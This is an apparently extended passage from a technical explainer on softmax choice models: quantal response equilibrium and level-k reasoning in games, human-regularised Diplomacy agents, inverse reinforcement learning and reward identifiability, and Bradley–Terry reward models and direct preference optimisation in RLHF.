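Unlike Nash equilibrium, QRE predicts that the larger prize will lead Row to play heads more than half the time. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recomputed McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for Ochs's data and obtained the same values of β, but not the same measure of overall fit.

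| Rounds | Row's heads: observed | Row's heads: QRE | Column's heads: observed | Column's heads: QRE | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50% | 28.5% | 20% | Infinite |

In rounds 33–48, QRE with a single fitted β reproduces both players' behaviour almost exactly, whereas Nash equilibrium misses each by about ten points. In the first block, QRE does much better than Nash equilibrium on Column but worse on Row. For the last four rounds, two methods of estimating β give opposite results. Fitting QRE gives an infinite β, which would suggest that the players had learned to choose perfectly. The other method works out what each action was worth against the opponent's observed play, then fits the softmax rule to those values. It gives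 β = 0, or pure chance, because both players chose the worse action more often than the better one.

Estimates of β from small samples are also unreliable. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 rounds each with a true β of 1.5, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

Errors have larger effects in some other games, because each player's errors change the other's best choice. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name an amount of money. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it also gets a bonus taken from the other player. Each player does best by naming slightly less than the other, so in the Nash equilibrium both name the lowest amount allowed. But if the bonus is small and the other player is a little unpredictable, naming a low amount gives up a lot of money for a very small gain. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that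 in some versions of the game, players in the softmax equilibrium almost always name amounts near the highest allowed.

### Can the model fit anything?

QRE became popular because it fitted many experiments. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that a good fit can be very weak evidence for the model. A researcher who can freely choose the distribution of the noise can find a QRE that matches any pattern of behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. This remains true if the noise must average zero and be independent across actions, or if it must have the same distribution for every action.

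Goeree and colleagues give an example of one person choosing between two options, worth 1 and 2. The better option has no noise, while noise adds 2 to the worse option's value with a probability of 90% and subtracts 18 with a probability of 10%. The noise averages zero, yet the person picks the worse option 90% of the time. To do the same in a game, a researcher can calculate what each action was worth against the opponents' observed play, which makes the players' beliefs automatically correct, and then choose each player's noise to reproduce that player's observed choices.

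The theorem does not cover softmax, which requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed. With one β for both players, softmax can only predict outcomes of Ochs's game that lie on a curve, and most patterns of behaviour are far from it. But researchers often weaken this restriction by estimating a new β for each version of a game, as McKelvey and Palfrey did for each block of rounds. Haile and colleagues report that a formal test on auction data rejected a single noise distribution across treatments. They also report that Camerer, Ho and Chong found a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games.

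In reply to an earlier draft of the objection, Goeree and colleagues proposed limiting how people respond to payoffs, without requiring a particular formula. They call a QRE regular if it meets four conditions:

- Every action has some chance of being chosen.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, makes it more likely.
- Within a game, an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

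These conditions exclude most outcomes of Ochs's game. Heads is better for Row whenever Column plays heads more than 20% of the time, so Row must then play heads more than half the time. Tails is then better for Column, so Column must play heads less than half the time. That leaves a rectangle covering 15% of all possible outcomes. (Goeree and colleagues get 16.7% for a similar game with a larger prize.) The first three blocks of Ochs's data fall inside the rectangle. The last falls outside, but it has only four rounds, so it is weak evidence against the model.

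The conditions also predict that raising Row's prize for heads will make Row play heads more often, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change. Several experiments have found the increase.

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, tested quantal response equilibrium across many versions of matching pennies. They let each participant have any utility function for money and almost any noise distribution, but required both to stay the same across versions. Under these assumptions, they could not reject noisy best response for 70% of participants. Under the usual assumptions of softmax noise and utility equal to money, they rejected it for about 70%.

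The softmax formula itself didn't fit the participants' errors. Very small and very large errors were both more common than it predicts, and moderate errors were rarer. Participants also favoured whichever action was at the top of the screen. The distribution of error sizes might partly reflect differences between people, since a group whose members all follow softmax with different values of β doesn't follow softmax as a whole.

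### Limited steps of reasoning

QRE assumes that players know exactly how error-prone everyone else is, which is a lot to expect from people playing a game for the first time. Level-k models drop this assumption. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy model, players make the best response to a mixture of all lower levels, weighted by how common each one is. The usual version of this model has one parameter, τ, the average number of steps of reasoning people take.

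The guessing game shows how level-k reasoning differs from Nash equilibrium. A large group of people each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0, because any higher average would give people a reason to guess lower. Level-0 guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3 and so picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8.

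If the levels in a cognitive hierarchy follow a Poisson distribution with τ = 1.5, 22% of people are at level 0 and guess at random, and 33% are at level 1 and guess 33.3. A level-2 player expects to face only these two groups, in the same proportions, so 40% of opponents should guess at random and 60% should guess 33.3. The average of those guesses is 40, so the level-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7.

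| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 23.9 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 0.55 | 33.3 | 29.4 | 28.5 |

With τ = 1.5, the average over the whole group is about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. Someone who worked out the Nash equilibrium and picked 0 would lose to most of those who reasoned less. QRE also predicts guesses above zero, but because errors around zero can only go upwards and everyone allows for them.

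In *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) compared the models on 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the others. Noise-based models such as QRE did better than models that limit the steps of reasoning in some of the studies and worse in others. The best of the established models was quantal level-k, which combines the two ideas. Its level-1 players use the softmax rule to respond to random play, and its level-2 players use the same rule to respond to what they expect from level 1. A two-parameter version based on the cognitive hierarchy predicted better still.

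Leaving noise out also distorts estimates of how far people think ahead. An influential earlier paper recommended τ = 1.5, but Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate for the ordinary cognitive hierarchy was between 0.51 and 0.59. At 0.55, 58% of people would be choosing at random. In that model every player above level 0 responds perfectly, so all the mistakes have to come from the random players. The low estimate may therefore reflect the missing noise more than people's depth of reasoning.

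A larger experiment gives more evidence that a model of how people play games needs noise. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 games, each with two players and two actions. Participants got no feedback between games, so they could not learn from the results. The researchers measured how much of a neural network's advantage over random guessing each simpler model achieved.

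| Model | Share of the network's advantage |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, softmax noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2, with noise and beliefs about others' noise varying by game | 96% |
| The same, with the mix of levels also varying by game | 97% |

The last two models still use a softmax rule, but a neural network sets its β for each game. People responded less to payoff differences in some games than in others, and the researchers built a complexity index from the games' features to predict which games these would be. In a second experiment, people took longer and were less sure of their answers in games that scored higher on the index, although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

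The fitted β for people's own choices averaged 9.3, while the β they seemed to attribute to their opponents averaged 1.1. This is far from the correct beliefs that QRE assumes. People may underestimate how carefully others choose, or they may believe that some opponents choose at random. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer had already developed a version of QRE in which players underestimate how responsive others are to payoffs. They used it in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* to connect QRE with the cognitive hierarchy.

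### Agents that play with people

A program can learn a game by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, good self-play methods approach a policy that won't lose on average in a balanced game, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee doesn't hold when players also need to cooperate, because the copies may settle on conventions that work perfectly among themselves but that no person follows. Training a program to imitate people's recorded moves avoids this problem, but the resulting program is often weaker than the people it imitates.

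*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. Its program searches for good moves but is penalized for departing from an anchor, a network trained to predict human moves. The penalty has the same form as Ortega and Braun's penalty for departing from habit, so the resulting policy chooses each move with probability proportional to its probability under the anchor times exp(βQ). If every player follows such a policy and the anchor gives all moves equal probability, the result is a QRE.

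For example, suppose the anchor gives one move a 90% probability and another 10%, but the second would win one percentage point more of the total score. The program still plays the first move 89% of the time at β = 10, but almost always plays the second at β = 1,000.

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues got a similar effect by using the human-trained network to guide a standard search method. The table shows the percentage of human moves each program predicted correctly, with the best search setting for each group.

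| Players | Imitation alone | Imitation with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go, professional | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains in prediction are small, but in chess they are largest for the strongest players, who presumably plan more. The gains in playing strength are much larger, and some settings that improved prediction also won more than 90% of games against the imitation program.

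Diplomacy is a harder test because its seven players have to cooperate and compete. They move simultaneously and try to control most of the 34 supply centres. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves. Jacob and colleagues found that penalised search with β = 10 predicted human orders about as well as imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation programs. With β = 1,000, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. An agent trained by self-play from scratch predicted only 29.1% of human orders, and one that began self-play from a human-trained network predicted 37.8%.

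*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same researchers, added the penalty to self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, draws β at random from a range of values when it predicts how people will play. This allows for both players who stick closely to human habits and players who pursue the best score, and it gives unusual moves more probability than a single β would. Diplodocus uses a high β when choosing its own move, so it can take advantage of its predictions without copying people's mistakes.

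Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of a program in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and all the players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength.

This is good evidence that the agents could play well among people, which earlier self-play agents had struggled to do even among programs that imitated people. It is less direct evidence about coordination, because a player can score highly in Diplomacy by exploiting others or by working with them. The benefit also depends on the human anchor, because softmax noise around a uniform anchor would make two equally good moves equally likely, even if people almost always played one of them. Diplodocus varies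 β to represent different kinds of player, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that β should also fall when a decision is harder.

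## How does a machine work out what a person wants from what they do?

The models so far start from what people want and predict what they do. A machine that learns from people has to do the reverse and infer their utilities from their behaviour. When the behaviour is a sequence of actions, researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour.

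### One walk past a café

Suppose a woman walks past café A to reach café B, and a machine compares two hypotheses about her preferences. Under hypothesis 1, she doesn't especially like B's coffee, so after accounting for the longer walk, A is worth 1 to her and B is worth −1. Under hypothesis 2, she likes B's coffee enough to make the walk worthwhile, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. Before she walks, the machine assigns the two hypotheses equal probability.

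The softmax rule gives the probability of what she did under each hypothesis. At β = 1, she would go to B 11.9% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 73.1% of the time under hypothesis 2. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of hypothesis 2:

0.731 / (0.731 + 0.119) = 86%

| β | Chance of B under hypothesis 1 | Chance of B under hypothesis 2 | Probability of hypothesis 2 after one walk |
|---|---|---|---|
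| 0.2 | 40.1% | 55.0% | 58% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 73.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 95.3% | 99.7% |

So β sets how much the machine learns from one action. If the machine assumes β = 0.2, it needs six such walks to become as confident as it would be after one walk at β = 1, and 19 to match one walk at β = 3. How much it learns also depends on which action she takes. If she had stopped at A, the probability of hypothesis 1 would have risen only to 77% at β = 1, because people who fit hypothesis 2 also stop at A fairly often.

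A practical learner has to consider far more than two reward functions, and it must compute the Q-values for each one before it can use it to predict behaviour. The main IRL methods differ in how they handle these two problems.

### A demonstrator who never errs

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed person, or demonstrator, acts optimally. A reward function then explains the behaviour if, in every state, the demonstrated action has a Q-value at least as high as any alternative. When the policy is known, its Q-values are weighted sums of the rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality and linear programming can find rewards that satisfy them all.

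Far too many reward functions pass the test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell added a criterion for choosing among them. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the program looks for the rewards that make the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a limit on the size of the rewards and a penalty that favours zeros. In the café example, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the largest margin comes from giving B a reward of 1 and A a reward of −1. The −1 comes entirely from the criterion, since nothing the woman did suggests that she dislikes café A.

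Mistakes cause a more serious problem. If she goes to B on nine days out of ten and to A on the tenth, both choices can be optimal only if the cafés are equally good. A learner that assumes every choice is optimal therefore has to ignore the fact that she usually prefers B.

### Keeping every reward function in play

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the café calculation to whole reward functions. They modelled the demonstrator with the softmax rule, applied to optimal Q-values:

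P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(βQ*(s, a))

Here Q* is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking the action and then acting perfectly, if the reward function is R. The score for each reward function R is the product of these probabilities over all the observed actions, multiplied by the prior probability of R. These scores define a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas Ng and Russell's method returns a single reward function.

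The prior can include knowledge about the task. For example, if the demonstrator is probably heading for a goal, the designer can favour reward functions with high values in a few states and low values elsewhere. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. If the demonstrator is optimal and the machine knows the demonstrator's whole policy, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero, so its criterion for breaking ties was in effect an assumption about what people want.

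A machine can choose how to act using the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. After one walk at β = 1, the average reward is 0.14 for café A and 0.72 for café B, so a machine sent to fetch the woman's coffee should go to B. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss, provided the machine acts in the same environment.

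The distribution over rewards is hard to compute. The PolicyWalk program starts with a random set of rewards, works out the best policy for them and proposes a small change to the rewards. It accepts the change if the new rewards are more probable given the demonstrations. If they are less probable, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new rewards' probability divided by the old rewards' probability. Over a long run, the rewards it passes through form a sample from the distribution. A small change in the rewards seldom alters the best policy much, so the program can usually adjust its previous policy instead of starting again.

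Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, and it recovered rewards and good policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. They used two simulated demonstrators, one that had stopped learning shortly before reaching the best policy and one that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither followed the softmax rule, so the method can tolerate some departure from that rule, at least when the demonstrator is close to optimal.

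Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in fairly simple environments, such as small problems with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since extended sampling-based Bayesian IRL to continuous states. The method samples Q-values and calculates the rewards from them, which takes much less computation than calculating Q-values from rewards.

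### Maximum-entropy IRL

The most widely used family of methods began with a study of taxi drivers by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They described each route by a list of features f, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner has to find the weights θ.

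Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had pointed out in 2004 that if a machine's routes have the same average features as a driver's, they also earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many different mixtures of routes have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues followed Jaynes and chose the most spread-out mixture. For a road network, where each turn has a predictable result, this gives

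P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Σ exp(θ·f(other route))

where the sum runs over all the possible routes. This is the softmax rule with whole routes as the options and β absorbed into the weights.

To fit the weights, the program increases the probability of the routes that drivers took. The logarithm of a route's probability is θ·f(route) minus the logarithm of the denominator, and the slope of that second term is the average of the features that the model expects. So the direction in which to change the weights is

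average features in the demonstrations − average features the model expects

Suppose three routes are identical except that they have 0, 1 and 2 hard left turns, and a driver averages 0.425 such turns per trip. With a weight of zero, the model gives the routes equal probabilities, so its average is 1 turn. The driver's average minus the model's is −0.575, so the program lowers the weight. If it changes the weight by the full difference each time, the weight goes from 0 to −0.575, then to −0.79, and eventually settles at −1. There, the model gives the routes probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, which average 0.425 turns.

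Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted weights for 22 features on a fifth of the usable trips and tested the predictions on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a route from the trip's start and end points.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
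| Largest margin, as refined in 2006 | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax on optimal Q-values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy improves modestly on predicting the fastest route. It also gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability, on a geometric average, as softmax on optimal Q-values did. Part of that advantage may come from restricting the model to a smaller set of reasonably good routes, which spreads the probability over fewer routes.

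### Optimal and soft Q-values

The last two models in the table both use a softmax rule, but one applies it to the choice at each junction and the other to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two points. One route branches off at the first junction, while the other two share a road and split later. A driver who follows softmax on optimal Q-values finds both roads at the first junction equally good, so she takes each half the time. The separate route then has a probability of 50%, and the other two have 25% each. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third.

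Softmax over whole routes predicts choices poorly when actions have uncertain results, because it treats luck as something a person can choose. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a safe path leads to a reward of 1, while a shortcut leads to either the same reward or −100, with even chances. Ignoring discounting, the safe path has a weight of e¹ = 2.72. The shortcut has half that weight, 1.36, for the good outcome and practically zero for the bad one. The model therefore predicts that a person will take the shortcut a third of the time, although its average reward is −49.5. Making the bad outcome even worse would hardly change the prediction. If someone always avoided the shortcut, a learner using this model would have to explain the behaviour by wrongly attributing some extra reward to the safe path.

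In 2010, Ziebart and two colleagues solved this with maximum causal entropy. It measures how spread out a person's choices are, given only what the person knows when making each one, and leaves out the randomness of the world. We can work out the resulting policy by starting from the last decision and moving backwards. At each decision, the policy should maximise the average Q-value plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. As with a single choice, the softmax rule does this, and the maximum it reaches is the log-sum-exp from Pitis's theorem. Call this maximum V. It is the value of the whole decision, so the decision before it should use V as the value of reaching this state. Repeating this for every earlier decision gives the soft Bellman equation:

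V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

The ordinary Bellman equation, which defines optimal Q-values, uses the maximum Q-value where the first line uses the log-sum-exp. The two agree in the limit as β approaches infinity.

In the three-route example, suppose every route is worth zero and β = 1. The fork on the shared road is then worth log 2, or 0.69, so the driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3 and each route with probability 1/3. In the shortcut example, the equation averages over good and bad outcomes before taking the exponential. This gives the shortcut a soft Q-value of −49.5, so the model predicts that the person will practically never take it.

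A person who follows softmax on optimal Q-values makes mistakes but plans as if she will make none later. A person who follows the soft Bellman equation values a road more if it leads to more choices. When three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the first model splits the probability 50–25–25, with 25% for each route on the shared road, while the second gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues regarded the 50–25–25 split as a defect, and the taxi data slightly favour their model. But if the two routes on the shared road differ only in which side of a small park they pass, giving each a third repeats the red bus/blue bus error of treating near-identical options as separate. A designer has to decide what counts as a separate route under either model.

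As before, the program solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, calculates the average features that the resulting policy would produce, and adjusts the weights by the difference between these averages and those in the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer show that this is equivalent to finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. A neural network can therefore replace the weighted sum, although the entropy argument no longer applies. According to Rawat and Rust, whose review appears below, the largest published application is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and trained on 110 million trips.

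### The same equations in economics

Economists had reached the soft Bellman equation two decades earlier. In 1987, John Rust studied how the maintenance superintendent of a bus company decided when to replace engines. A perfect decision-maker would treat two buses in the same state the same way, but in the records the superintendent treated buses with similar mileage differently. Rust supposed that the superintendent knew things about each bus that were missing from the records. He modelled this hidden information as a random shock to the value of each action, which the superintendent observes before choosing.

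The superintendent always takes the action with the highest Q-value plus shock. If the shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, his observed choices follow the softmax rule, as in McFadden's models of single choices. If the shocks also have mean zero and scale 1/β, the expected value of the best action before he sees them is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), which is V in the soft Bellman equation. Economists call these dynamic discrete choice models.

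*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) concludes that maximum causal entropy IRL is "nearly isomorphic" to dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel shocks. The methods of fitting are similar too. The algorithm in Rust's original 1987 study adjusts the reward parameters in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equation in an inner one. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid much of this work by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data. Under the softmax rule, the difference between two actions' Q-values can be calculated from the odds of choosing one over the other, without any planning.

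The economic interpretation gives a reason for valuing extra options. A driver with two routes can avoid whichever one turns out to be blocked, so the fork is worth more to her than a single road. This interpretation also changes what a machine should do with its conclusions. If the woman goes to café A one morning because she has seen a friend inside, she made no mistake, and a machine that steered her to B would do her a disservice. If she went there because she was distracted, she might be glad of the correction. Both accounts lead to the same equations, so the machine cannot tell from her choices which is true.

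The assumption that her hidden reasons are independent from one walk to the next is a strong one. If she avoids A for a month because she quarrelled with its owner, the same reason explains every walk, but the model counts thirty walks as thirty separate pieces of evidence about the coffee. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists assume independence largely to keep the calculations manageable.

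### What remains ambiguous when the human model is right

Even if the softmax model is exactly right, β is known, and the machine has watched the person long enough to know the whole policy, it still can't determine the reward function. If there are ten states with three actions each, specifying a reward for every state and action takes 30 numbers. But the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown number for each state.

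These unknowns correspond to potential shaping, a way of changing the rewards without changing behaviour. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. This is like paying the woman a bonus when she enters a street and taking it back when she leaves. The new Q-value of every action in state s is the old one minus Φ(s). Since all the actions shift by the same amount, their differences and the softmax probabilities stay the same. A machine can't tell from her behaviour whether she enjoys being in the street outside café A and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about it at all.

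When rewards depend on the next state, they can also be redistributed among the possible next states without changing the person's choices. Suppose café B seats customers by the window half the time. Rewards of 3 with a window seat and 1 without have the same average as rewards of 4 and 0, or of 2 either way. The modeled person responds only to the average, so the machine can't discover how much she likes the window. It also can't determine the scale of the rewards if β is unknown.

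Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other. Confusing two such reward functions is therefore harmless if the machine will act in the environment where it observed the person, but it can matter if that environment changes.

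For example, at a junction the woman turns left for café B, which is worth 1 to her, or right for café A, which is worth 0. With β = 1, she turns left 73% of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of each action's probability is always a reward function that fits her choices perfectly. Here it gives −0.31 for turning left, −1.31 for turning right and 0 for the coffee. If the cafés swap places, a machine with the true rewards will usually turn right, but a machine with the fitted rewards will keep turning left.

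This is consistent with Gleave and Toyer's proof that potential shaping preserves the soft policy whatever the transition probabilities, because their proof covers bonuses attached to the state the person actually reaches. The fitted reward attaches the bonus to the turn, based on where the turn leads on the old map, so it becomes wrong when the map changes.

Fu and colleagues found a similar failure in 2018 with a simulated four-legged robot. A popular imitation method had learned a reward that depended on how the robot's body originally worked, and that reward failed completely when they disabled two of the robot's legs. Their own method, adversarial IRL, learns a shaping term separately and removes it. The robot that used the remaining reward learned a new way to crawl. They proved that this method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, but only for cases where actions have predictable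 results and the reward depends only on the state.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for staying at home. If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do after prices or taxes change. It is safer to observe the same person in different environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the person follows the soft policy.

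### What a perfect demonstrator hides

A machine can learn much less about what a person wants if that person never errs. If the woman always chooses the better café, a thousand visits to B show only that she prefers B to A. She would make the same visits whether B was worth 0.1 more to her than A or 10 more, so the machine could not tell from them whether B was worth a ten-minute detour in the rain.

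If she follows the softmax rule with β = 1, the machine can infer the gap in value between her two options from how often she makes mistakes. Choosing B 52.5% of the time implies a gap of 0.1, 73% a gap of 1, and 95% a gap of 3. If she chooses B on 73 of 100 visits, the machine can place the gap between about 0.6 and 1.5 with 95% confidence.

In the café example, a higher β made a single walk more informative because the question was which of two fixed hypotheses was true. Measuring the size of a gap requires her to make some mistakes, but not too many. When the true gap is 1, estimating it to within half a unit takes about 80 visits at β = 1 and about 1,550 at β = 0.2. At β = 10, she chooses the worse café only about once in 22,000 visits, so her choices are almost indistinguishable from a perfect chooser's. The most informative β for a gap of 1 is about 2.4, where she goes to the worse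 café about one time in twelve.

Mistakes also let a machine observe a person's behaviour in more states. A perfect demonstrator never enters most of the states she could reach, so reward functions that differ on those states fit her behaviour equally well. A noisy demonstrator sometimes enters one by mistake, and the machine can then see how she tries to recover.

Even if β is unknown, the machine can compare gaps in value. If she chooses B over A 73% of the time and A over a third café 88% of the time, the second gap is twice the first. These inferences depend on her making large mistakes less often than small ones. If she made mistakes at a fixed rate, the machine could not use them to infer the size of the gap.

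## How is the rule applied to comparisons, corrections and other feedback?

People can reveal what they want without acting on it themselves, for example by picking the better of two video clips, pushing a robot's arm aside, switching the robot off or telling it what to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a machine can use the softmax rule to interpret all of these kinds of feedback, and can therefore combine them.

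### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The designer has to specify the choice set and a grounding, ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The grounding is necessary because a reward function applies to behaviour, and a sentence or a push has no reward of its own. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

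P(c) = exp(βr(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(βr(ψ(c′)))

where r is the total reward of a behaviour and the sum runs over the choice set. If an option could stand for several behaviours, their average reward takes the place of r.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | That path |
| Comparison | The two paths on offer | That path |
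| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent by the push |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or finishing the planned path |
| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | A random path that fits the words |
| State of a room | Every state the room could have been in | A random history that leads to that state |

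The last row covers evidence that people give without meaning to. If the shoes by a door are neatly lined up, somebody made the effort to arrange them, so a robot can infer that it should not scatter them.

Suppose a robot arm can carry coffee past a laptop at a distance of 10, 20 or 30 cm. The three paths are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the laptop's owner if she cares about the distance, and all the same if she doesn't. The robot assumes β = 1.

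In a demonstration, she guides the arm herself and chooses the 30 cm path. She would do this 67% of the time if she cares and 33% if she doesn't, so the demonstration favours caring by 2 to 1. In a comparison, the robot shows her the 10 cm and 30 cm paths and she picks the 30 cm path. She would do this 88% of the time if she cares and 50% if she doesn't, which favours caring by 1.8 to 1. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence because she rejected only one alternative.

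For a correction, suppose the robot starts along the 10 cm path and she pushes the arm 10 cm further from the laptop. Her push moves the arm at only one moment, so the grounding has to supply the rest of the path. Jeon and colleagues keep the start and end fixed and spread the push smoothly between them. In a simple version with five points along the path, moving the middle one by 10 cm moves its neighbours by 5 cm. The new path passes 20 cm from the laptop.

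If she could have pushed the arm by 0, 10 or 20 cm, the probability of a 10 cm push is 24% if she cares and 33% if she doesn't. A 10 cm push is therefore evidence that she doesn't care, by 1.4 to 1, because she passed up a bigger one. But Jeon and colleagues also describe an older approach that treats a corrected path simply as an improvement on the robot's path. The choice set then contains only those two paths, and the same push is evidence that she does care, by 1.5 to 1. If a bigger push was awkward or didn't occur to her, the first calculation is wrong to treat it as an option she freely turned down, which is the same mistake as in the example of the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

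### The Bradley–Terry loss

In RLHF, developers mostly use comparisons between two answers to a prompt. The reward model they fit to the annotators' choices is usually a language model altered to produce a single score instead of text. For two options, the softmax rule is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

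There is no β because developers usually set it to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. Each comparison contributes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

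Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the probability would have been 38% and the loss 0.97.

Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the other's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the strength of this adjustment as 1 − σ(gap), which is the probability the model assigned to the choice the annotator didn't make. In the example, it is 0.38. Moving each score by that amount widens the gap to 1.26 and cuts the loss to 0.25. The adjustment is strongest when the annotator makes a choice the model rated very unlikely, so a careless label can have a large effect.

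*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading a score as an absolute utility. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt wouldn't change the loss, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

### Direct preference optimisation

Once the reward model is ready, developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. They also penalise it for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they started with. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that the best policy under this penalty is

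π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/κ) / Z

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, κ is the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is Ortega and Braun's formula for a chooser with habits, with the reference model supplying the habits. Papers usually call the penalty weight β, but it describes the training and not how reliably annotators choose.

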